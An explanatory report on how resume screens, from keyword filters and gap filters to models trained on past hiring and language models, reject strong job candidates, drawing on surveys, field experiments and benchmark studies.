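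Bobko and colleagues have a reasonable point about the ranking, and the exact order of the better predictors is uncertain. For resume screening, it matters more that range restriction could explain part of the very low figure for experience, because employers often select on experience. If everyone in the hospital's accounts department had at least three years' experience when hired, a study of that department can't show how people with one year would have done. Oh and colleagues also note that the usual corrections don't directly fit hiring in several stages. But even at 0.18, the 1998 estimate from before the revision, screening on experience would pass only 16 of the 100 strong candidates, compared with 12 at 0.07 and 10 in a random draw.

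## Which qualified people do employers' filters exclude?

Real filters repeatedly exclude the same kinds of strong candidates, such as those who never finished a degree, spent time out of work or describe their skills in words the employer didn't use. Marian Doyle belongs to all three groups. The model of a screen with a validity of 0.3 leaves out this pattern, because its errors fall at random among the strong candidates.

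The figures usually quoted about such people come from the *Hidden Workers* report by Fuller and colleagues. Besides the 2,275 executives, they surveyed 8,720 workers in the same three countries in May and June 2020. Just under half were "hidden workers" at the time, meaning they worked part-time but could work full-time, had been looking for a job for a long time, or weren't looking but would work in the right circumstances. The rest had been hidden workers before finding full-time jobs.

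### What the executives reported

A survey asked executives whose companies had recruiting software whether their hiring system filtered out people who could do the job but didn't fit the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skill jobs, roughly those below graduate level, 94% said yes. For high-skill jobs, 88% did. These are shares of employers, not of qualified candidates. "Sometimes" counted as a yes, so an employer that rejects 1% of qualified applicants would count the same as one that rejects 60%. The phrase "hiring system" can cover recruiters as well as software. As shares of everyone surveyed, including employers without the software, the figures are about 59% and 55%.

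The report also found that 78% of business leaders thought filtering removed at least half of their middle-skill candidates. That figure covers all rejected candidates, so it doesn't show how many were qualified.

Of the executives, 47% said that half or fewer of their middle-skill hires over the previous three years had met all the requirements in the posting, and only 21% said that all of their high-skill hires had. Recruiters evidently waive requirements, which a knockout filter can't do. If "strong" means good enough to be hired, a filter that enforced the whole posting would have rejected at least half of the strong middle-skill candidates at nearly half of these employers.

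The report provides less evidence on whether hidden workers do well once hired. At companies that had hired more than 40 of them in the past year, about 60% of executives rated hidden workers' productivity and quality of work above that of other staff. At companies that had hired none, about 30% did. The first group had seen hidden workers on the job, but a company disappointed by its first few would probably not have hired more than 40.

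Fuller and colleagues also describe hidden workers' success rate in job applications as dismal. On average, those who had applied for jobs in the past five years had sent 25 applications, which led to five invitations to a further round (20%) and 1.7 full-time offers (7%). In the 2026 Greenhouse data, which cover all kinds of applicants, only about 3% of applications led to a first interview and 0.5% to a hire. The years and employers differ, but without a comparison group, the 7% offer rate doesn't show that filters reject hidden workers more often than other applicants. The average of 25 applications is also hard to reconcile with the report's own higher country averages of 32 in Germany, 117 in the United States and 173 in Britain.

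All of this evidence comes from people's opinions and memories. The executives were chief executives and senior human resources staff, who may not know how their company's ATS is set up. Accenture, which advises employers on these matters, helped design the surveys and contributed staff for free, and the report's lead author was a paid member of an Accenture program. The employer survey dates from early 2020, before employers could use the language models behind chatbots to read resumes.

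### Where the 27 million comes from

The report's estimate of 27.4 million hidden workers in the United States is often taken as a count of people whom software rejected. Fofanah, for example, cites the study as counting more than 27 million people screened out by automated processes. The number actually comes from a model of the labor force, built in three steps:

1. The model starts with 12.3 million people in government survey data: part-timers who couldn't get more hours for economic reasons, the long-term unemployed, and people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.
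2. It adds people who hadn't said they wanted full-time work but who, going by past patterns, would move into it within a year. The total is now 21.6 million.
3. It estimates how many more would do so if gender, family income, disability and care duties no longer held anyone back, which brings the total to 27.4 million.

No step in the model involves a job application. Of the 27.4 million people in the final total, 63% already have part-time jobs and 33% are not looking for work. Only 4%, or 1.2 million, are long-term unemployed and searching. Screening software has surely rejected many of the 27.4 million, and a quarter of the hidden workers surveyed said they were discouraged from looking. But the model can't be used to estimate how many would be working full-time if the software had let them through.

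### Requirements that accumulate

Job descriptions tend to get longer because companies add new requirements without removing old ones. For middle-skill jobs, 72% of the executives said their company reused the old posting or changed it slightly, and only 8% said it wrote a new one. For high-skill jobs, the figures were 38% and 25%. Only about a third of employers consulted the manager who would supervise the new employee, or someone already doing the work, so often nobody who knew the job could remove requirements.

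A filter that requires every item on a list works like several filters in a row. If each requirement keeps 90% of strong candidates, independently of the others, going from five requirements to fifteen cuts the share who pass from 59% to 21%. The real losses are smaller because requirements overlap in whom they exclude, but each added requirement still removes someone. Fuller and colleagues point out that this person may have years of experience and lack only the skill that the employer added most recently.

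Long lists of required skills also exclude people, even when no software screens the applications. In a survey cited in the report, 47% of recent college graduates had decided against applying for a job because they didn't have every skill listed. Employers have no record of those decisions, which don't show up even as rejections.

### Degrees

A degree is often one of the added requirements. In an earlier report, *Dismissed by Degrees*, Fuller and Raman's team found employers asking for a four-year degree in middle-skill occupations where the people doing the work didn't have one. This is a better test than asking executives for their opinion, because it defines "strong" as doing the job. Suppose that six of the ten people in the hospital's accounts payable department have no degree and all ten do their work well. The hospital's knockout question would have rejected those six if it had been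 in place when they applied.

The six may have learned the job at the hospital, which weakens the comparison. Their work shows that a person can do the job without a degree, but not that an applicant without one is as likely as a graduate to do it well. That depends on how well a degree predicts job performance, and the meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues gives no figure for this.

According to Fuller and colleagues, employers asked for higher qualifications after the 2008 recession than people already in those jobs had, and relaxed their requirements when workers became scarce in 2021. In March of that year, the data company Burning Glass estimated that two-thirds more postings stated "no experience required" than in 2019. The work itself is unlikely to have changed that much, which suggests that many of these credentials were preferences and not necessities. They may still have had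 some predictive value, since an employer with too many applications has reason to use a quick filter that predicts performance only slightly, and to drop it when there are fewer applicants.

Filters that require specific licences or certificates can exclude qualified people in the same way. A veteran who learned a trade in the army may have no civilian certificate for it, and the filter would then reject their application however skilled they are.

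### The same skill in different words

Paul Renner, Doyle's closest rival for the hospital job, did identical work at the next desk at the furniture wholesaler for the same six years, and the two differ only in how they describe that work.

| Term in the posting | Renner's resume | Doyle's resume |
|---|---|---|
| accounts payable | "accounts payable clerk" | "paid suppliers" |
| SAP | "SAP" | "SAP" |
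| Excel | "Excel" | "payment spreadsheets" |
| reconciliation | "invoice reconciliation" | "matched supplier bills to deliveries" |
| vendor management | "vendor management" | "settled suppliers' complaints" |

An exact-match screen takes the five terms from the posting, converts each resume to lower-case text and searches it for each term. It finds five in Renner's resume and one in Doyle's, so with a threshold of three it passes Renner and rejects Doyle. The search treats a missing phrase as a missing skill, and no later step can correct that error. Some programs trim word endings so that "invoices" matches "invoice", but trimming can't match "supplier" with "vendor". A list of synonyms can, if someone included that pair.

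The threshold exaggerates differences in vocabulary. Suppose applicants with all five skills each have the same probability of using the posting's word for any given skill, independently of the words they use for the others. If that probability is 90%, then 99% of them reach three matches. At 50%, half of them do, and at 30%, only 16%. Someone who has spent a career in the hospital's industry may be close to the 90% case, and someone from another industry may be close to the 30% case.

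Fofanah built this mechanism into the simulation in which a keyword screen rejected 239 of 500 qualified candidates. The simulation used 35 skills, each with synonyms, acronyms and alternative titles. The program assigned each candidate skills, labeled the candidate qualified or not, and only then chose the words for those skills at random. The keyword screen passed anyone who matched at least 40% of the required terms. Fofanah states that this design made the direction of the result predictable. Fofanah also argues that the screen's failure most affects people from non-traditional backgrounds. That is plausible, but the simulation can't test it because it chose everyone's wording at random.

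In the same simulation, the similarity screen does better than the keyword screen only if the employer sets a suitable cut-off. Its 51 mistaken rejections came at a cut-off of 0.49. At a stricter cut-off of 0.60, it rejected 51% of qualified candidates, slightly more than the keyword screen did, and a quarter of the people it passed were unqualified, compared with a tenth for the keyword screen.

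Employers also have no standard cut-off to copy. At 0.70, Fofanah's similarity screen passed only 11% of qualified candidates. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems*, by the same author, reports that the share passed stayed high at every cut-off from 0.60 to 0.85. The two simulations had much the same design but gave different results at 0.70. An employer would have to test a cut-off on its own applications, including some that a person has read and judged.

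### Gaps in employment

Like the 94%, the 48% of employers who filtered middle-skill applicants on employment gaps are a share of only some of the employers surveyed. Fuller and colleagues asked this question only of employers whose software filtered or ranked candidates, so about 28% of all employers surveyed used the gap filter. These employers reasoned that people with more recent experience have better skills. But a filter that measures only the length of a gap can't distinguish lost skills from a difficult pregnancy, a sick parent or a military spouse's move to a new base.

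Field experiments can test how employers treat resume gaps without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers add gaps to invented resumes at random, send the resumes to real vacancies and count the replies. A "strong" applicant here is one who looks as good on paper as the others except for the gap.

For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 resumes to 3,000 postings for sales, customer service and office jobs in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. Employers called back about 7% of applicants who had been out of work for one month and 4% of those out of work for eight months, a fall of about 45%. Beyond eight months, more time out of work made almost no difference. For comparison, an earlier US experiment found that resumes with black-sounding names received about 33% fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

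The penalty was larger in cities where jobs were plentiful. Kroft and colleagues argue that this fits employers who take a long search as a sign that others have already rejected the applicant. Where jobs are scarce, good people also search for a long time, so a long search is weaker evidence of rejection. Fading skills can't easily explain the difference between cities. If Kroft and colleagues are right, an employer that wrongly rejects Doyle also makes the next employer more likely to reject her, because her gap is longer by then.

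A similar experiment, reported in *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2016), found that the length of unemployment had no detectable effect on callbacks. The researchers sent 12,224 applications to 4,594 office vacancies in eight US cities. The applicants were women aged 35 to 58 with college degrees who had been out of work for zero to 52 weeks, and about 10% got a callback. The paper compares six experiments, including its own. Two found a clear penalty for unemployment, two found none, and two found one only in some cases. The Zurich experiment found a penalty only after 18 months of unemployment, and the Swedish one found it only for less skilled jobs, after nine months of unemployment.

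Age may explain why the studies' results differ, since employers can learn little from a few months out of work about someone with a 20-year record, and nearly all of Kroft and colleagues' applicants were 33 or younger. Farber and colleagues checked this in Kroft and colleagues' data and found the largest effect among applicants aged 19 to 22, but the second largest among those aged 31 to 39, so the effect doesn't simply shrink with age. Farber and colleagues call their own attempts to reconcile the studies ad hoc.

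This result is also a rough check on the survey. If 28% of the employers in this experiment had automatically rejected anyone with a gap of more than six months, applicants out of work for a year should have received about 28% fewer callbacks than those who had just lost their jobs. The estimated difference in the odds is 1%, with a margin of error of about 17% either way. Hard gap filters were therefore probably much rarer among these employers in 2012–14 than in the 2020 survey. The filters may have become more common in between, or they may count only gaps between two jobs and ignore a current one. Some executives may also have reported a filter that their company didn't apply.

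Taking any available job to fill an employment gap can reduce an applicant's chance of a callback. Some of Farber and colleagues' applicants had worked as a cashier, shop assistant or restaurant server while looking for office work, and their callback rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower. The researchers suggest that automated first-stage screening may score such resumes lower, but they didn't test this. Applicants aged 55 or over also had a lower callback rate, by two to three percentage points.

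Doyle's gap came from caring for her father, and the evidence on care breaks is closer to her case. Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, applied for 9,022 British vacancies on behalf of invented mothers. The callback rate was about two points lower with a gap of two and a half years than with no gap, and a sentence explaining that the applicant had left to look after her children made no difference. With standard errors of about 1.4 points, the two-point difference could be chance. It is also small next to an overall callback rate of roughly a third, which can be worked out from the summary by the Behavioural Insights Team, the British research group that took part in the experiment. (Resumes that gave years of experience in place of dates did better than either version.)

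In *Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025), professional recruiters in Flanders rated invented candidates lower if they had taken a break to care for a child, partner or parent than if they had been continuously employed. Unemployed candidates scored lowest. The recruiters mainly worried that carers would be less available for work. Saying that a candidate could stay late or change hours raised carers' ratings, though they still scored below the continuously employed, and it did not help unemployed candidates. Because the recruiters saw only short profiles, the ratings may overstate how much they would penalise these candidates when reading a full resume.

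None of these experiments shows whether employers are wrong to count gaps against people. Random assignment makes the invented applicants equal, but real people with gaps might still do worse on average once hired. *BiasLab* (2026), a test of the opinions that language models express about hiring, notes that research on gaps has mostly studied stigma and pay, and seldom performance on the job. Even if a gap predicts slightly worse performance, a knockout filter treats gaps much more harshly than the recruiters in these studies did. In Kroft and colleagues' experiment, where the penalty was severe, applicants who had been out of work for eight months still got a callback from 4% of employers, while a six-month filter would have rejected them all.

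## Do screens trained on past hiring choose better than recruiters?

In 2014, Amazon began building software to rate resumes. The tool gave applicants one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project. *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool after it showed bias against women* (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2018) reports that the developers trained the tool on resumes Amazon had received over the previous ten years.

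Besides penalizing the word "women's", the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* attributes this to how few of Amazon's engineers had presumably attended them. Amazon edited the model to treat such terms as neutral, but had given up on the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure that the model wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*. Poor performance may have been another reason. The version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018) says that the tool's results were almost random, in which case it would have been of little use even if it had treated men and women alike.

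Outsiders still don't know exactly which outcome Amazon's model predicted or how many strong candidates it would have rejected. They also don't know whether Amazon's recruiters treated the same resumes any better, so they can't tell whether replacing the recruiters with the model would have hurt or helped women.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Any model trained on past hiring has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Models that vendors train on how an employer's current staff play computer games have the same problem.

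Developers can handle the missing outcomes in several ways, and their choice can greatly affect someone like Marian Doyle. Before the hospital added its degree question, it hired 40 of 200 applicants with degrees and 5 of 100 without. If its recruiters had interviewed 100 of those with degrees and 20 of those without, developers could derive three different scores from the same history.

| What the model learns to predict | Graduate's score | Doyle's score |
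|---|---|---|
| Whether recruiters interviewed the applicant | 50% | 20% |
| Whether the hospital hired the applicant, counting people it never interviewed as failures | 20% | 5% |
| Whether the hospital hired the applicant, using interviewees only | 40% | 25% |

A model trained to predict who gets an interview imitates the recruiters, including their mistakes. Counting the 80 non-graduates who never got an interview as failures assumes that the recruiters were right about all of them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) say in *Hiring as Exploration* that both methods are common, but reject them because these methods confuse a recruiter's decision with its quality.

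Counting only interviewees avoids this confusion, and the graduate then scores 1.6 times as high as Doyle instead of four times. But the 20 non-graduates whom recruiters interviewed may have been the best of the 100, in which case 25% is too high for the rest. Twenty people are also too few for a precise estimate.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li and colleagues tested two models on records from a Fortune 500 company hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. The data cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their resumes alone, and about 10% of the people they interviewed were hired. In this study, a strong candidate is someone who would get and accept an offer if interviewed.

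The simpler model is a logit LASSO, a regression that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and drops variables that contribute little. Li and colleagues trained it on the education, work history, referrals and demographics of the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It then chose interviewees from the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 onward, and the researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants. When given one interviewee the company hired and one it didn't, the initial model ranked the hired person higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

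This model picks whoever has the best predicted chance. If it underrates a group, it interviews few people from that group and gets little evidence that could correct the mistake. The researchers' other model therefore adds an exploration bonus for applicants who are unlike past interviewees. It uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances:

$$s(x) = \hat{p}(x) + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'\,V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}.$$

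Here $x$ is the list of the applicant's traits, $\hat{p}(x)$ is the predicted chance of being hired, $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant, and $V$ measures how much evidence the training data contain about each trait. The weight $\alpha$ is 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the hospital's model uses only whether a person has a degree, and its averages come from the 120 past interviewees. With a single yes-or-no trait, $V$ is the number of interviewees with the trait times the number without it, divided by the total, or 100 × 20 / 120 = 16.7. Five-sixths of the interviewees had degrees, so Doyle is 5/6 away from the average and a graduate is 1/6 away.

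| Applicant | Predicted chance | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 0.25 | 1.96 × 0.833 / √16.7 = 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Graduate | 0.40 | 1.96 × 0.167 / √16.7 = 0.08 | 0.48 |

Doyle gets the interview although her predicted chance is lower. The bonus falls as evidence comes in. If the hospital interviews another 22 people without degrees and hires a quarter of them, the graduate moves back ahead, 0.507 to 0.504. If it hires half, the predicted chance for people like Doyle rises to 38%, and they stay ahead.

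At the real company, each method chose the same number of interviewees, with these results:

| Who chose the interviewees | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Prediction alone | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Prediction plus exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Hiring yield is the share of interviewees who are eventually hired. Comparing yields gives a minimum number of false negatives, though not a false-negative rate. Recruiters interviewed 2,275 people in the test period. A 10% yield would mean about 230 hires, and the estimated 32% yield would mean about 730 from the same number of interviews. If the estimate is right and the company had jobs for them all, the recruiters rejected at least 500 people whom the company would have hired.

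About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Selecting on prediction alone would have cut the number of them interviewed from roughly 215 to 95, while adding the bonus would have raised it to about 550. A screen can therefore find more strong candidates overall and still reject more of those from a particular group.

Both models' inputs included race and gender. When Li and colleagues removed these variables from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring yield fell slightly. With a quota that made the prediction-only model's selections match the mix of applicants, the hiring yield was only about 10%. The researchers think this is because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however many strong ones the batch contained.

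### Estimating what would have happened

The 32% and 27% are estimates, because many of the people the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

The researchers first compared the models with recruiters on applicants who had been interviewed, whose outcomes were known. They built another model to predict how likely a recruiter was to pick each applicant, then ranked the interviewees by this likelihood and by the prediction-only model. Of those whom only the recruiter ranking placed in the top half, 7% were hired, compared with 17% of those whom only the prediction-only model placed there. The exploration model did about as well as the prediction-only model. But this comparison may be unfair to recruiters, who could have been good at removing hopeless applicants before the interviews and poor only at ranking the rest.

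The yields in the table come from reweighting. Suppose recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain type, and the model would have interviewed all of them. Each interviewee of that type then counts as 20 people. This works only if the interviewees resemble the other 19 in ways the data don't record. The company's software put applications into standard fields, and recruiters never met applicants at this stage, so they knew little that the researchers didn't. They did see some extra details, such as the name of an applicant's college, where the researchers recorded only its rank.

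The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The strictest recruiters did not have the best interviewees, as they should have if recruiters could spot quality that the data missed. This supports the reweighting.

Because applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, it was also possible to look directly at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the exploration model were hired, compared with 6.3% of those below the median. For the prediction-only model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the standard errors are large enough that either could easily be chance. The differences are also much smaller than the gap between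 10% and 32%, though they compare halves of a borderline group rather than each model's top-scoring applicants. The evidence that the models beat this company's recruiters is fairly strong, but the estimate of a threefold improvement depends on the reweighting.

Neither model ran live, so when a model chose someone recruiters had not interviewed, the researchers had no outcome to feed back to it. It therefore learned more slowly than it would have in use, and the researchers found no clear sign of learning over the 16 months. In a simulation where Black applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired all of them, the exploration model detected the change much sooner than the prediction-only model, which had been selecting very few of them for interviews.

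### Being hired is also a proxy

If interviewers undervalue people who change careers, a model that predicts hiring will also score them too low, but its hiring yield will still look excellent. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a test against the company's own standards.

Job performance ratings were available for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the training period. Among the 180 employees with usable ratings, those whom recruiters were most likely to pick were less likely to get the top rating. Employees with higher scores from either hiring model were slightly more likely to get the top rating, but this could be due to chance. The exploration model's score did predict promotion.

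These results give no sign that recruiters were accepting a lower hiring yield to find better workers. They also don't show that recruiters prefer bad workers, because everyone in the sample had already passed the interviews. Someone recruiters would normally reject, but who was hired anyway, probably had some other strength, which would make recruiters' preferences look worse among employees than they are among all applicants.

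### How well do recruiters read resumes?

For *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, Lerner and Bergman (2024) asked 76 technical recruiters to each judge about 30 engineers' resumes. All the engineers had done mock interviews on interviewing.io, a practice site that Lerner runs. "Strong" here means an engineer passed their first mock interview. The recruiters said they would interview 62% of the engineers, and 55% of their decisions were correct.

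The recruiters' confidence was a poor predictor of who would pass. Engineers they gave a 0–5% chance of passing passed 47% of the time, and those they gave at least a 95% chance passed 64% of the time. Two recruiters reading the same resume agreed on whether to interview the person 64% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random 62% of the time would agree 53% of the time.

If about half the engineers passed, 55% accuracy corresponds to a validity of roughly 0.15 in the bell-curve model used earlier. If a screen that accurate passed the top 100 of 1,000 applicants, it would find 15 of 100 strong candidates, compared with 10 for a random draw. This is only a rough figure for recruiters in general, because people who seek out interview practice aren't typical applicants and a single mock interview is a noisy measure of ability.

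The median recruiter spent 31 seconds on a resume, 25 when accepting the candidate and 44 when rejecting them. Most said they had rejected people for a missing skill, but the best predictor of rejection was not having worked at a well-known technology company. Lerner and Bergman found that spending 15 more seconds was associated with 34% better accuracy. They didn't assign reading times at random, though, so some resumes may have been both slower to read and easier to judge. Lerner's earlier experiment, *resumes suck heres the data*, found that reading time made no difference.

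Two ordinary machine-learning models, trained on data from other users of the site, predicted how candidates would do in the mock interviews better than the recruiters did. The models used only a few facts, such as years of experience and whether the person had attended a top-ten school or worked at a top company. The recruiters could see all of this and more, so they seem to have done worse because of how they weighed the information.

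*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) tested whether people can improve on software by overruling it in unusual cases. At 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, even when their applicants were similar. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* reports that the test increased this time by 15%, and that people hired for other reasons were more likely to quit or be fired.

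That result doesn't justify the same deference to a resume model. A job test collects new information from applicants, whereas a resume model reweighs what they have written. Software that assesses interviews also collects new information, and *A Brave New World of Hiring* found that such software predicted applicants' later employment better than recruiters did. Staying in a job is also a proxy, since a mediocre worker with no other offers may stay for years.

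### Interviewing the people recruiters rejected

Interviewing rejected candidates anyway is the most direct way to find out whether they were strong. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in which a large company did this for software engineering jobs at one location. A model trained on several hundred thousand past applications scored about 40,000 new ones and estimated that roughly 800 of the applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these applicants and left the other half to its recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

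When recruiters decided on their own, they interviewed about half of the candidates the model had picked and rejected 30%; the rest withdrew. When the company interviewed candidates the model had picked but recruiters would have rejected, 37% passed and received an offer. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the recruiters favoured, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Many had no referral, lacked prior work experience, or had a degree from a less prestigious college.

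The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so these rejections were false negatives and not due to a lack of places. Judging from the figures, about 44 of the roughly 400 people left to the recruiters were false negatives, which is at least two-fifths of the people in that group who would have passed.

Cowgill also found that new employees whom only the model had picked added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude proxy for a programmer's value, even at a company that reviews every contribution, but they don't depend on an interviewer's opinion.

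The experiment provides only limited evidence for replacing recruiters, because the model was used to add interviews and never to remove them. The 800 people who scored above its 10% cut-off were only 2% of the applicants but produced about 30% of the company's hires from this pool. The other 70% of hires scored below the cut-off, so the company would have lost all of them if it had used the same cut-off to reject applicants. The company chose 10% to limit the number of extra interviews, and a lower cut-off would have excluded fewer of these hires.

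Recruiters didn't seem to correct the model's choices much. They agreed with 85% of its picks when told about them, compared with 60% when they judged alone. After accounting for the model's score, Cowgill found that the recruiters' own ratings added nothing to predictions of who would pass. The paper is a March 2020 draft with placeholders for some comparison figures. Cowgill's CV (2026) doesn't list it among selected publications or papers under review. Its main design is stronger than in most hiring studies, but its exact numbers deserve less confidence than Li and colleagues' published ones.

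### When does a model correct old mistakes?

The model in Cowgill's experiment learned from past offers and counted everyone who had never had an interview as a failure. The same method gave Doyle a score of 5%, but Cowgill attributes its success in the experiment to recruiters' inconsistency. Their choices vary with mood and from one recruiter to the next, so they sometimes interview people they would usually reject, and the records then show how those people did.

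Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between one applicant with a degree and one without, and interview the person without a degree a share $q$ of the time. If $p_1$ is that person's chance of passing and $p_0$ is the graduate's, a model trained on offers compares $qp_1$ with $(1-q)p_0$. It favours the person without a degree only if

$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}.$$

Suppose 60% of people without degrees would pass an interview and 40% of graduates would, so the recruiters' preference for degrees is a mistake. When recruiters choose between one graduate and one non-graduate, a model trained on the resulting offers corrects the mistake only if they interview the non-graduate more than 40% of the time. If they interview the non-graduate in 45 of 100 pairs, the records show 27 offers to non-graduates and 22 to graduates, and the model learns to pick the non-graduate every time. If they do so in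 only 30 pairs, the records show 18 offers to non-graduates and 28 to graduates. The model then always picks the graduate, which is worse than the recruiters, who picked the non-graduate 30% of the time.

Larger mistakes are easier to correct. If only 20% of graduates would pass, the threshold drops to 25%, and the same 30 interviews are enough. Cowgill (2019) points out in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that expert recruiters may therefore produce worse training data than less consistent ones.

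A developer who trains only on interviewees, as Li and colleagues did, compares 60% with 40% directly. The model then needs enough interviews with non-graduates for a reliable estimate, and those interviewees have to be typical of other non-graduates, but they don't have to make up 40% of the total. An exploration bonus deliberately adds such interviews. Neither method corrects the interviewers' prejudices, which affect who gets an offer.

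A model's weights don't show whether it will choose more or fewer people with a given trait than recruiters would. Cowgill notes that a model can penalize a trait and still help people who have it, if recruiters penalize it more. Amazon's model could have marked down resumes containing the word "women's" and still recommended more women than Amazon's recruiters did, or far fewer. Finding out would require comparing the people the model and the recruiters would each have chosen.

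Knockout filters remove the variation a learned screen needs. Since the hospital began rejecting everyone without a degree, it has gained no new records of how such people perform, and no training method can recover that information. An exploration bonus would not help Doyle either, because her application never reaches the model.

A learned screen can have a similar effect on its successor. It applies the same rule to every applicant, so the accidental interviews that provided its data on unusual candidates stop. If the hospital later retrains the model only on people it selected, the new version may keep rejecting a group that has since become stronger, unless the hospital reserves some interviews for applicants with low scores.

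## How well do language models judge resumes?

A general-purpose language model could score Marian Doyle's application without records of the hospital's past hires, but the selective labels problem returns when anyone tests how good its scores are. Many researchers avoid this problem by constructing resumes for which they already know the right answer.

### Choosing the better of two resumes

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from 186 job descriptions posted on Greenhouse. For each job, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base resume that met exactly the required ones. Deleting one, two or three required qualifications at random produced a weaker candidate, and adding one, two or three preferred ones produced a stronger one. A candidate counts as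 stronger than another if they have everything the other has, plus something else the posting asks for.

Nine models then compared the resumes in pairs, picking one resume or declining to choose. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the model picked the better candidate, so declining counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 96%. The table gives results for seven of the models. The third column covers real software engineering resumes from Reddit, and the last is calculated from the published error rates on constructed pairs.

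| Model | Picked the better candidate, one difference | Three differences | Real resumes | Picked the weaker candidate, all constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 92% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 87% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 90% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 70% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 43% | 2% |
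| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 66% | 18% |

Most failures were refusals to choose. Llama 3.3 70B looks worse than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but it rarely picked the weaker candidate. If the employer passes undecided cases to a recruiter, a refusal takes up the recruiter's time but doesn't exclude a strong candidate. But a ranking has to put someone first. If a coin toss settled every refusal, Llama 3.3 would get about 82% of pairs right and Llama 3.1 about 78%.

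All the models did worse when only one qualification separated the candidates. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such close comparisons are common in competitive hiring, where many applicants cluster near the cut-off.

The researchers also tested pairs with identical qualifications, where the right response is to decline to choose. On software engineering resumes, GPT-5 declined 98% of the time and Llama 3.1 declined 18% of the time. Some models described the two candidates as equally qualified but still chose one, citing better formatting even though the formatting was similar.

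All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have replaced most of them.

### From constructed pairs to job performance

A score of 96% on these pairs shows that a model can apply the posting's requirements, which are themselves proxies. It is not a validity of 0.96, because the posting defines which candidate is better. Suppose two copies of Doyle's resume differ only in that one lists a bachelor's degree. The hospital asks for a degree in its posting, so the test would count a model as correct if it picked the copy with the degree, whether or not a degree helps anyone pay suppliers. A model that always picked the candidate with more years of experience would score 100% on pairs that differed only in experience. Yet prior experience had a correlation of just 0.06 with job performance in the meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues.

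The pairs also leave out trade-offs. Doyle has six years' experience and no degree, while a rival might have a degree and one year's experience. Neither has everything the other has, so the test has no right answer for them, but recruiters make choices like this all the time. Castleman and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, so their test is better at ruling out bad models than at showing that a model can find the best employee.

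Newer models scored much lower on a messier task. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,759 resume-job pairs from a public dataset that labels each pair as a fit or not. "Strong" here means that the resume is labeled "fit". Given one fit and one non-fit, GPT-6 Luna scored the fit higher 65% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower scores don't mean that language models have become worse, because these resumes differ in many ways at once and mistakes in the labels would lower even a perfect model's score.

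With a cut-off chosen on separate data, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the fits, partly because it passed only 37% of all pairs, although 51% were fits. At that pass rate, a perfect screen would still have rejected about 27% of the fits, and a random one 63%. GPT-6 Luna, with a looser cut-off, rejected about 42%.

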